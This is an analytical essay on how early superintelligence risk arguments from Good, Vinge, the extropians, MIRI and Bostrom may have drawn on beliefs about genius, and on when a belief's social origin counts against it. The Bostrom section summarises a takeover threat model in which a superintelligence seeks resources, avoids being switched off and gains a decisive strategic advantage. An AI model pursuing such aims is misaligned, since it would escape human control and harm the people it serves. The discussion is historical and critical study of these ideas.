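# How Early AI Risk Arguments Drew on Ideas about Genius

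## Where the early arguments about superintelligence came from

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain of interest. The first detailed arguments that such a system could overpower humanity came from a few small groups between roughly 1990 and 2014. These were the extropians, technological optimists who wanted to overcome ageing and other human limits; the SL4 mailing list; the Singularity Institute, a charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong; and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Many people belonged to more than one of these groups.

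Early writers on superintelligence compared machines with clever people at several points in their arguments. Their beliefs about clever people therefore matter, especially their views on genius, the idea that a few people have abilities different enough from everyone else's to change history by themselves.

Security engineers use the term threat model for a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, including who or what causes it. In the founding communities' main threat model, roughly, engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they do. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and human ability falls far behind. This process is called the intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence has different goals from its makers and is able to get its way. Authors varied the details, but they usually traced the idea of an explosion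 to one paragraph by I. J. Good.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Turing had already warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", as Wilks recounted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species would still feel humbled.

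An early version of the intelligence explosion appears in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Good expected that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. Good advised giving them the aim of serving human beings.

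The famous version appeared a few years later in Good (1966), *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, which most later authors date to 1965. It grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to an author's note that flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints along with the paper's central paragraph.

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He measured the machine against the cleverest individual rather than against a laboratory, a firm or a profession.

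Good then observed that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so the machine is a better designer than any single person. He concluded that it could design even better machines, which requires a further assumption. If one brilliant person had built the ultraintelligent machine, a designer who far surpassed that person could presumably improve on it. But if a thousand engineers built it, using tools and results inherited from earlier engineers, a machine could outdo each of them individually without outdoing what they achieved together. Good did not discuss this difference in his paragraph.

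Good inferred that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from better machines designing better machines. Whether it would depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If the first machine adds one unit of design ability, its successor half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, every machine is better than the one before, yet the total gain never exceeds two units. If each machine instead adds a tenth of the ability it already has, ability grows without limit. Both cases are consistent with the definition and with the observation about machine design, so we can only decide between them by knowing how difficult each further improvement is. James Barrat, in a book extract that Gizmodo published, called Good's reasoning "a simple and elegant proof", but it proves an explosion only if we already know that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

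Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The danger is that this condition might not be met, and Good's remedy is odd because it relies on the machine itself to supply the method of controlling it. Some quotations omit the condition. For example, a collection of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth stops just before it, which makes the claim appear unconditional.

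Good was, on balance, enthusiastic. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He also held that the designers would first need to understand more about the brain, or human thought, or both. So he proposed a "subassembly theory" of memory and meaning, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells act together as units. Neuroscientists could test the subassembly theory, but Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion contains only three references and no measurements.

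### Vinge and the extropians

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, added a timeline to the argument. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this break the "Singularity". He wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

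Vinge based his forecast largely on progress in computer hardware, which had been remarkably steady for decades. That trend gave the forecast some support, but Vinge also had to assume that faster hardware would lead to greater intelligence.

Vinge also widened the range of causes. Besides a superhumanly intelligent computer, Vinge considered large computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users would count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Three of these four causes involve people, and Vinge treated superhuman machines and improved human beings as closely related cases of the same event.

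Vinge based his expectation of speed on evolution, the best analogy he could see. In a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he noted that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can model the world in their heads, so they make progress much faster. Vinge expected a greater intelligence to bring another such acceleration and to create still more intelligent successors in even less time. His analogy places the human advantage inside people's heads and includes little about the instruments and institutions they use to check their ideas. He did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, given people's natural competitiveness, but he thought they could still influence its starting conditions.

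The extropians were a natural audience. According to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement, Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, with the futurist FM-2030 as third founding member, as their following grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. The institute published a newsletter, held conferences and ran an email list, then still a novelty. The list had a wide reach for its size. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive.

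These people argued about Vinge's view in September 1998. Hanson wrote that he and More both disputed Vinge's claim about timing, and that Vinge had merely pointed More to an earlier reply to Bostrom. Finney (1998), a programmer and regular contributor, replied to Hanson's message. Hanson had used general principles of selection and evolution to try to predict how future minds would behave. People in the thread took the attempt seriously, reasoning that humans might be like ants to such minds and still foresee some of what they would do. The short exchange connects Vinge with three of the list's best-known members and shows that they disagreed from the start.

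### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

The SL4 list split off from the extropians' list around 2000. Its name stands for "shock level four". Yudkowsky had proposed that most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he started the new list to discuss the most shocking ones. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early participant, says the main topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. Members disputed whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous. The memoirist was "eventually convinced" but adds that some people remain unconvinced. The memoirist was writing more than twenty years later and is unsure who was on which list, so the account is better evidence of the mood of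 the discussions than of the order of events.

Yudkowsky was meanwhile thinking about starting an organisation. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted on 1 September, he asked other list members how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had found their first funders and volunteers. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote. The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and became MIRI in 2013.

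Yudkowsky extended Good's argument mainly by treating docility as the central problem. His goal was "Friendly AI", a machine whose aims would remain good for people however capable it became. Writers at the institute argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, so a machine with carelessly chosen goals would probably have the wrong ones. This part of the case draws little on any view of genius, since even an unintelligent machine can have badly specified goals. The intelligence explosion increases the scale of the consequences.

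The idea of an intelligence explosion also changed slightly in the retelling, from Good's machines that design better machines to something closer to one mind working on itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credited Good with proposing that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then see further ways to improve.

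In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky quoted Good's paragraph and recast the explosion as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. This is the question of the shrinking steps. Yudkowsky presented it as an open problem, whereas Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers are still working on it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Good alongside economists' models of growth and studies of whether ideas are becoming harder to find.

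The same concern led the group to write about human reasoning. The SL4 memoirist recalls that members felt they were "all too stupid to help" with Friendly AI, and that the problem was less a lack of intelligence than not knowing how to think. After the memoirist failed at some basic probabilistic reasoning in one exchange, a frustrated Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

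### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Oxford

That interest in reasoning soon reached a larger public through Oxford. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, at first for three years, with money from the technology author James Martin, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter from a book by Tom Ough, puts Martin's total gift to the university at more than £70 million, of which FHI received a small portion. Bostrom and Sandberg, one of his first recruits, had both joined the extropians in the 1990s. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom says he looked for "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet.

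FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement. AI was not yet a core subject of the institute's academic research. In November 2006 FHI started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future. Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky wrote for it, and in 2008 they used it to debate whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. LessWrong grew out of the blog in 2009 and came to host the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, several of which discuss Einstein.

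By then the Oxford and California groups were working together. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom co-wrote a handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, whose last section is about how to ensure that machines more intelligent than humans use their intelligence for good. The old ties have outlasted FHI, which closed in 2024. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate about AI between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, all active on the extropians' list around the turn of the century.

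Sandberg recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, and that its chapter on AI got "out of hand" and became *Superintelligence*. Participants at an FHI conference in January 2011 read an early manuscript, and the book appeared in 2014.

It gave the threat model its most complete form. Bostrom judged AI a more plausible route to superintelligence than the improvement of human brains, and wrote the speed of the explosion as a ratio:

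rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the system does most of the design work itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence too.

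Bostrom also described what might follow the intelligence explosion. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be benevolent. Superintelligences with very different goals would still have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One with a large enough lead would have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, sufficient to dominate the world, and people would probably get only one chance to prevent this.

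To show what such a lead could mean, Bostrom compared people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Because this is a real case, it is better evidence than an analogy with an imagined machine. But Bostrom also noted that the human advantage had compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the one before. A gifted person alone in a forest has no such power over gorillas. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from the individual brain and how much from those accumulated achievements.

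### Evidence and prior belief

None of these writers had a superintelligence to observe, so they reasoned from hardware trends, the evolutionary record, and the differences between human minds. Four assumptions recur in their arguments. Good's definition suggests that intelligence lies on one scale, on which a machine can pass the cleverest person and keep going. Vinge comes close to saying that thought alone can discover most things. The gorilla comparison relies on the assumption that ability brings power, and the picture of one machine racing ahead is easiest to believe if progress comes from a few large insights. Each of these assumptions could be a finding about the world, but people who prized exceptional minds might also have believed it before they ever considered machines. It is therefore an open question which assumptions came from evidence and which came from what the founding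 communities already believed about clever people.

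## When the social origin of a belief counts against it

A cultural prior is a belief that people bring to a question because of the group they belong to, before looking at the evidence. The founding communities' high opinion of exceptional minds may have been one. Treating a cultural prior as a refutation of the ideas people built on it is sometimes simply a mistake, though in other cases a similar argument against those ideas is sound.

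### Mannheim and Bloor on the causes of belief

The sociologist Karl Mannheim made the general claim in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that what people think depends on their social position. Karl Marx had already said this about class. Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity on Karl Mannheim* (2019) explains that Mannheim wanted a wider account, which covered family background as well as class and gave nobody a privileged position outside these influences. A Marxist who explains an economist's views by the economist's class therefore has to accept that Marxist views can be explained in the same way.

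Mannheim softened the claim for intellectuals, who he thought were relatively free of class ties and could see more sides of a question. This conclusion favored his own group. He also largely exempted mathematics and the natural sciences.

David Bloor, a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh, dropped the exemption. In 1976 he proposed the "strong programme", a plan to explain scientific beliefs sociologically, including the successful ones. *Strong Programme*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his four requirements. An explanation should be causal, identifying the conditions, social or otherwise, that produce a belief. It should be impartial, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones. It should be symmetrical, using the same types of cause for both. It should also be reflexive, applicable to sociology itself.

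The third requirement, the symmetry principle, is that the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. Bloor aimed it at historians and philosophers who explain true beliefs by good reasons and bring in social causes only for errors. *A Tension in the Strong Program* (Shahryari, 2021) gives the philosopher Imre Lakatos as a clear case. Lakatos divided the history of science into an internal part, which follows rationally from the scientists' methods, and an external part, which needs psychology and sociology to explain it. Bloor objected that the historian then has to decide who was right before explaining anything. His principle requires only the same kinds of cause, not the same causes. For instance, two chemists might take opposite sides in a dispute because each follows a different respected teacher.

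Critics often took Bloor to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. He rejected that reading when Briatte (2007) put it to him in *Interview with David Bloor*. He wanted "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and the principle presupposes that they differ. He also did not think that scientists ignore evidence. In *Sociology of knowledge*, Bloor (1998) treats reasoning and sense experience as necessary for scientific knowledge but insufficient without conventions and institutions.

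Shahryari raises a harder objection. Bloor also argued that reasons are themselves social, because what counts as evidence depends on assumptions that a community shares. If so, a historian who explains truths by reasons and errors by social pressure is using the same kind of cause for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object. This is a problem for Bloor's full programme, but judging the early AI risk arguments takes only the much weaker claim that true beliefs have social causes too. That claim is enough to show that a belief's social cause doesn't make it false.

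### Genetic fallacies and debunking arguments

Someone who concludes that a belief is false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. A debunking argument reaches a more modest conclusion, that the belief is unjustified, and it needs three premises:

1. A particular process explains why these people hold the belief.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
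3. These people have no other evidence for the belief that is independent of the process.

An astronomer in the early seventeenth century might believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a prince with court posts to fill favours that theory. A rival who infers from this that the Earth stands still commits the genetic fallacy and reaches a false conclusion. The debunking argument does show that the astronomer's belief, though true, is unjustified, because ambition explains it, the astronomer would have held it under this prince even if the Sun went round the Earth, and the astronomer has never checked it.

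With a telescope, the astronomer can see that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system cannot produce these phases. The astronomer is as ambitious as before but now has some independent evidence, so the third premise fails. If instead the prince favours the theory because advisers have compared its predictions with observations, the second premise fails, because pleasing the prince has become an indirect way of following the evidence. Most people hold most of their scientific beliefs in roughly this way, by trusting a group whose approval depends on somebody having checked.

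The second premise also comes in degrees, which Bayes' theorem makes explicit:

odds after learning that a group believes something = odds before × (chance of the group believing it if true ÷ chance of the group believing it if false)

If a group was 90% likely to adopt a belief whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is one, and learning that the group holds the belief should not change the odds that it is true. If the group was 90% likely to adopt it if true and 30% likely if false, the group's belief triples the odds. A completely successful debunking argument brings the ratio down to one. The genetic fallacy requires a ratio well below one, which means the group must be more likely to believe something when it is false. Such groups are rare, and a critic who thinks they have found one needs to show it.

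### The culture of AI safety research

There is some sociological evidence for the first premise, although it mostly concerns the successors of the founding communities. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the habits by which people in the field produce and accept claims. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes their description of these people as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" from machine learning. That description leaves out many researchers who work on present harms such as biased hiring software.

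In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an Overthink podcast interview, Ahmed recalls that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also interviewed people in the field. According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they analysed four places where the culture forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

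They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that it sustains itself because recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a computer science student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins a campus group, finds a job through a career website and posts research on the forums where the next student will read it. Much of this research is not peer-reviewed. Ahmed adds in the interview that the community was not very large in 2022 but had plenty of money. Recruits, she says, came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

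This is good evidence that social processes spread beliefs about AI risk. In *aog's Shortform*, aog, a member of the community, similarly writes that views on AGI look suspiciously correlated, as if people had picked them up from their networks rather than worked them out. If so, a thousand believers may amount to only a few independent judgements. But aog adds that this isn't unique to AGI. A field that had grown up around a true and neglected claim would also have forums, funders and prizes, so the study does not settle the second premise of a debunking argument.

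It also does little to show where the ideas came from. Generous grants and well-paid careers cannot explain much of what the extropians believed in the 1990s, when their movement was still small.

Testing the second premise requires evidence on whether the field has ways of catching its own mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals and behaviour. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties. The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to 27.8%, and only one person did the coding. A paper reporting a new result can also rarely cite a replication of it. Even so, the pilot gives some reason to worry that errors in this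 field last longer than they should.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. It cites researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI could repeat the mistakes of the ape-language experiments fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what their animals did. But the field is not completely closed. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, maps the field's collaboration networks and describes researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies.

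A belief's origins can also explain which questions people ask, and using them this way is not a fallacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects AI safety's intellectual roots to eugenics. It argues that these roots make anti-Blackness hard to address within the field, and that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies leave out the harms of anti-Blackness. Anyone can check the second claim by reading the frameworks. If it is right, the history may help to explain the omission. Concluding that advanced AI could not escape human control would require a different argument.

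### Cegłowski's outside view and MIRI's reply

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, wanted to cast doubt on the risk itself. In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he distinguished judging a strange claim by its arguments (the inside view) from judging it by the people making it and their setting (the outside view). He imagined robed visitors who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour with them, you may be unable to find a flaw in their case, but you can tell from everything about them that they are a cult.

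Cegłowski raised both inside-view and outside-view objections to belief in superintelligence. His inside-view objections, which include examples of a cat and emus frustrating more intelligent opponents, don't depend on anyone's motives. From the outside, he thought the belief looked like a religion, with a godlike being, a sense of urgency, a need for money and, by his count, four separate routes to immortality. He also suspected that clever people imagine a superintelligence in their own image. He compared them to children in a tent who "project their own shadows" on the sides and take them for a monster.

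The comparison with religion supports only part of a debunking argument. It gives a reason why people might want to believe in superintelligence, but people can also want to believe things they have good evidence for. The suspicion that these writers based their picture of a powerful machine on their picture of themselves is more useful here, because it is a definite claim that can be checked against their texts.

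Cegłowski's best outside argument is about the listener. He borrowed it from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man had found one crackpot history after another completely convincing, although they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that his feeling of conviction was very weak evidence on such subjects. This is a proper debunking argument, because a skilled enough arguer would have convinced him whether or not the conclusion was true, and he had no independent way to check. Cegłowski described many believers in superintelligence as "freakishly smart" and able to out-argue anyone, so he thought their listeners should be similarly wary.

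MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* followed in 2017. It accepts that people are biased and that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but denies that bias can settle what advanced machines would do. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and someone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost. The reply gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. You can mock both equally well, so mockery doesn't help you tell who is right, whereas showing that a claim implies 0=1 works only against the second clown. This is the point about ratios again, since an objection that applies equally to true and false claims has a ratio of one.

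MIRI is right about the logic, but the Wright brothers are an example that favors its case. Someone who had bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won almost every time. MIRI answers that predictably missing every "first" is acceptable when experiments carry little risk and a fatal flaw when they don't. That is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely.

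MIRI also holds that once you have heard someone's arguments, it hardly matters whether they looked like a crank. That is true if you can judge the arguments reliably, but Alexander doubted that he could. MIRI concedes that work on existential risk must rely heavily on abstract argument because tests are so costly. People then have to judge many premises by how plausible they seem. A group that admires clever individuals may find some premises more plausible than other people do, and this bias matters most when there is little other evidence.

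The most useful part of the reply is a list of five propositions. If MIRI stopped believing any one of them, it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two of them are that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal, and that self-improvement could produce a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. We can investigate both without knowing the motives of the people who believe them.

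### Sceptics have motives too

The symmetry principle requires the same curiosity about people who doubt that intelligence matters so much. Some of them could have a motive to play it down, just as programmers and mathematicians could have a motive to play it up. Officials, managers and politicians hold granted power, which exists because others obey, trust, pay or authorise them. If ability alone could override an office, the office would be worth less to its holder. Experts in law, ethics or social science may also dislike a picture of the future in which only technical talent counts.

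Nobody seems to have measured how common these motives are, but some remarks suggest they exist. Cegłowski ended his talk by telling his audience not to let "the geniuses running your industry" talk them into anything. A philosopher who co-hosts Overthink complained that people who are not experts in philosophy appropriate its ideas for cultural capital. David Krueger, a professor of AI, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Scholars who have spent years earning credentials have an obvious reason to discount a self-taught writer like Yudkowsky. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions not wanting to take the "ego hit" of admitting that a long-held scepticism was wrong.

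Financial incentives don't consistently favour one side either. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Yet the same article argues that AI companies advertise the dangers of their products to present themselves as the responsible people to build them. Transformer's main funder, the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

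A motive for holding a belief is not enough to discredit it. People can have motives both for claiming that intelligence brings power in a given situation and for denying it, and one of those views must be true.

### A three-step test

A fair examination of the early AI risk arguments can proceed in three steps:

1. Find the assumption in the text. There should be a passage that states it or a step that fails without it. An author's personality or friends are not enough.
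2. Ask what independent evidence supports it. The evidence should be able to persuade someone who doesn't share the author's view of clever people.
3. Remove the assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows, perhaps in a weaker form.

Copernicus, for example, openly assumed that heavenly bodies move in circles or combinations of circles, an idea astronomers had inherited from the ancient Greeks. Tycho Brahe's careful measurements of Mars provided independent evidence against this assumption, because Johannes Kepler could not fit them to a circular orbit. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, which improved the theory's predictions, and kept the claim that the planets go round the Sun. A critic who had rejected the whole theory as a product of Greek prejudice would have rejected this true claim along with the mistaken one about circles.

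Writers on AI risk often leave their assumptions unstated. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) is a review devoted entirely to the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk. The first step therefore requires some interpretation, and it is fairest to choose the weakest assumption that would make the argument work. Two assumptions may also support the same step in an argument, so that the conclusion still holds if either is removed but not if both are. It is therefore worth removing them together as well as one at a time.

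Stated more exactly, the four assumptions to test are these:

1. Intelligence lies on one scale. We can rank all minds, human or machine, from less to more intelligent.
2. Thought alone can discover most things. A good enough thinker needs few experiments and little new data.
3. Ability brings power. A mind that is much more capable than others will be able to get its way with them.
4. Progress comes from a few large insights. Small contributions from many people matter much less.

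## What the founders believed about exceptional people

The idea of genius combines the claim that a few people have abilities far beyond everyone else's with the claim that these abilities let them change history by themselves. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second, since a brilliant person may have no important problem to work on, or no way to act on the solution. The founding communities clearly accepted the first claim. Their views on the second are harder to determine, and Yudkowsky, who wrote about it most, gave reasons for and against it.

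### From guardian spirits to test scores

The historian Darrin McMahon begins *Divine Fury* (2013) with the *genius* of the ancient Romans, a guardian spirit that accompanied a man from birth. In eighteenth-century Europe, the word came to mean an exceptional person. McMahon suggests that geniuses took over part of the role of saints and prophets, because admirers thought geniuses could see what others couldn't.

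In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton tried to show scientifically that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life. His main evidence was that eminent men tend to have eminent relatives. But prominent families also pass on money and introductions, so this evidence can't show how much of their success came from inherited ability. Galton saw no reason why a man born with great intellect should ever be "repressed". But New Humanist's *From Tolstoy to The Beatles to Elon Musk* quotes the journalist Helen Lewis pointing out that Galton had seen human beings "bought and sold at a market". The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) notes in *The Problem with Intelligence* that even Galton thought achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability.

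The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman wanted to identify future geniuses. Alfred Binet had designed a test in 1905 to pick out French schoolchildren who needed special help, and did not intend it to rank everyone else. In 1916 Terman published an expanded version that gave each person an IQ, which he took to measure innate ability. He later followed more than a thousand high-scoring children into adult life. William Shockley scored too low to be included in the study, but went on to share a Nobel Prize for the transistor. In a review of Lewis's book, Jon Minton contrasts Terman's search for future geniuses with Galton's profiles of people who were already famous.

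Lewis rejects much of this tradition in *The Genius Myth* (2025). According to a review in The Spectator, she holds that nobody can measure genius and that it belongs to teams and settings more than to individuals. Careers that look inevitable in hindsight depended on many accidents. She also asks why people argue fervently over whether Elon Musk is a genius, but not over Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. Her comparison shows that the label depends partly on fame and a good story, but not that people have similar abilities. Minton complains that Lewis never defines the word.

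### Yudkowsky on Einstein

In *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the quasi-religious view of genius. He had once thought Einstein had something like magic. He changed his mind after reading *The End of Time* by the physicist Julian Barbour, which describes the controversies Einstein already knew about when he started work. Barbour also points out where Einstein failed to apply his own methods.

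Yudkowsky concluded that people confuse social status with research potential. Because Einstein's fame is so rare, they assume he had an equally rare inner quality before he was famous. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who had met the young Einstein would have seen another brilliant young man and no sign of destiny.

"Geniuses are rare, but not all that rare," Yudkowsky wrote. Einstein also had to choose an important problem, find a new way to attack it, persist for years and solve it before anyone else. He suspected that most brilliant people who achieve little fail at one of these, often the choice of problem. One reader objected that if Einstein himself was the reason everything went right, choosing well was part of his genius. That is a fair point, but it makes genius a mixture of judgement, persistence and reasoning power, and someone can have a lot of one without the others.

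Yudkowsky thought that people differed in ability. He refused to call Einstein "an ordinary bloke oversold by the media" and accepted that most people today could not do better than Einstein. But as a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities, he thought this could change. He reasoned that if exceptional minds have ordinary physical causes, people can learn those causes and produce better minds.

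This view also suited Yudkowsky personally. He wrote that he had an important problem and an angle of attack, and that people kept asking to see his "aura of destiny". If great work doesn't require one, a self-taught writer without it can hope to do such work. As with the sceptics' motives, his personal interest in the view doesn't count against the argument.

### Admiration for Jaynes, Conway and chief executives

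Later that year Yudkowsky published two much more reverent essays on consecutive days. In *The Level Above Mine* he recalled lending a friend a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on probability. The friend compared Jaynes to "a thousand-year-old vampire", because vampires in fantasy stories grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky understood the comparison and asked whether he gave the same impression. The friend said no, a little awkwardly. Yudkowsky asked another friend to name someone with substantially more native intelligence than he had. That friend thought for a moment and named the mathematician John Conway.

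Yudkowsky considered several explanations for this. The friend might never have seen him work on a subject he had fully mastered. Conway's brain might be specialised for mathematics and less good at AI research. Or Yudkowsky might be "strictly dumber than Conway, dominated by him along all dimensions". He took this last explanation seriously enough to write partly for some younger reader who might overtake him. Hanson replied that the kind of mathematical ability Yudkowsky prized was not so closely correlated with intellectual accomplishment.

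In *Competent Elites*, published the next day, Yudkowsky extended his admiration to executives and investors. He had expected venture capitalists to be "fools in business suits" until he heard one of them, Steve Jurvetson, refute a comparison between biological immune systems and defences against harmful nanotechnology. Later he attended a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. He found that they understood difficult topics faster than most people and made fewer mistakes, and they also seemed happier and "more alive". He was surprised by how much the world was "stratified by genuine competence". He argued that a world run by such people still goes wrong because reliable good judgement requires an astronomically high level of intelligence, experience and rationality. On this view, even the most impressive people fall far short of what a mind could be.

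Yudkowsky himself raised the main objection, that the sample was "incredibly cherry-picked" because the organisers were the kind of people who would invite him. Commenters added that he was judging people by an intuitive sense of who seemed smart, and that companies choose chief executives partly for their ability to seem smart. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks struck him as "formidable, somehow", although he thought Brooks had a bad theory of AI and remembered nothing stunning in his talk. Yudkowsky also noted in the comments that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average, so something besides competence had probably helped them.

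*Competent Elites* appears in the contents of the *Original Sequences* but not in the later edited version of the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, which keeps *The Level Above Mine*. Whatever the reason for the cut, readers of the later version saw Yudkowsky's awe of mathematicians but not of chief executives.

### Two beliefs that critics often merge

These essays express two beliefs about genius. The first is a reverent belief that a few people stand far above the rest and that a perceptive observer can feel it. The second is that nothing magical separates Einstein from other people and that minds far better than his are possible. Yudkowsky held both at once, comparing Jaynes to a vampire while denying that Jaynes had a "magical aura of destiny".

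The case for superintelligence depends on the deflationary view that even Einstein's mind was an arrangement of brain cells, but it doesn't require reverence for him. If that view is right, engineers might be able to build a better mind, which they would have little hope of doing if Einstein's were a gift from heaven.

But the deflationary view makes it harder to argue that a superintelligence would be powerful straight away. Einstein relied on earlier physicists, a well-chosen problem and years of work, so a machine with a better mind might need something similar. Yudkowsky could reply that such a machine would choose its problems well and never get tired, but it would still need what others had already found out. Someone who feels that Jaynes had a "terrifying swift perfection" may overlook this need, because they can easily picture a machine that goes directly to the right answer.

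### Test scores and von Neumann

People in these circles also gave some weight to early test scores. In August 1999, members of the extropians' list wondered how to verify that Yudkowsky was really nineteen. One suggested a check based on the Study of Exceptional Talent, a programme for children with very high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had taken the SAT in 1991, at age eleven.

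Six years later, Yudkowsky (2005) gave the score as 1410 out of 1600 in *The ways of child prodigies*, a message to SL4 about a Korean boy who hoped to build flying cars. He warned readers not to expect too much from an early score. If a childhood test predicts adult achievement imperfectly, the best forecast for an exceptional child is closer to the average than the test result was. He then admitted that he had spent years telling himself "I will not revert to the mean." His parents had tried to keep his ability from going to his head by insisting that social skills and experience mattered more. He wrote that this instead fixed "the sovereignty of intelligence" in his mind.

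In the same message, Yudkowsky puts a limit on that sovereignty. At about thirteen, he thought he had disproved a famous theorem by Georg Cantor, but a week later he found the flaw in his proof. At first he resented the theorem and looked for another disproof. Then he realised that his failed attempt gave him no more reason to doubt this theorem than any other, and he stopped looking. He credited his rationality for this, and thought that a merely clever child might have become a crank.

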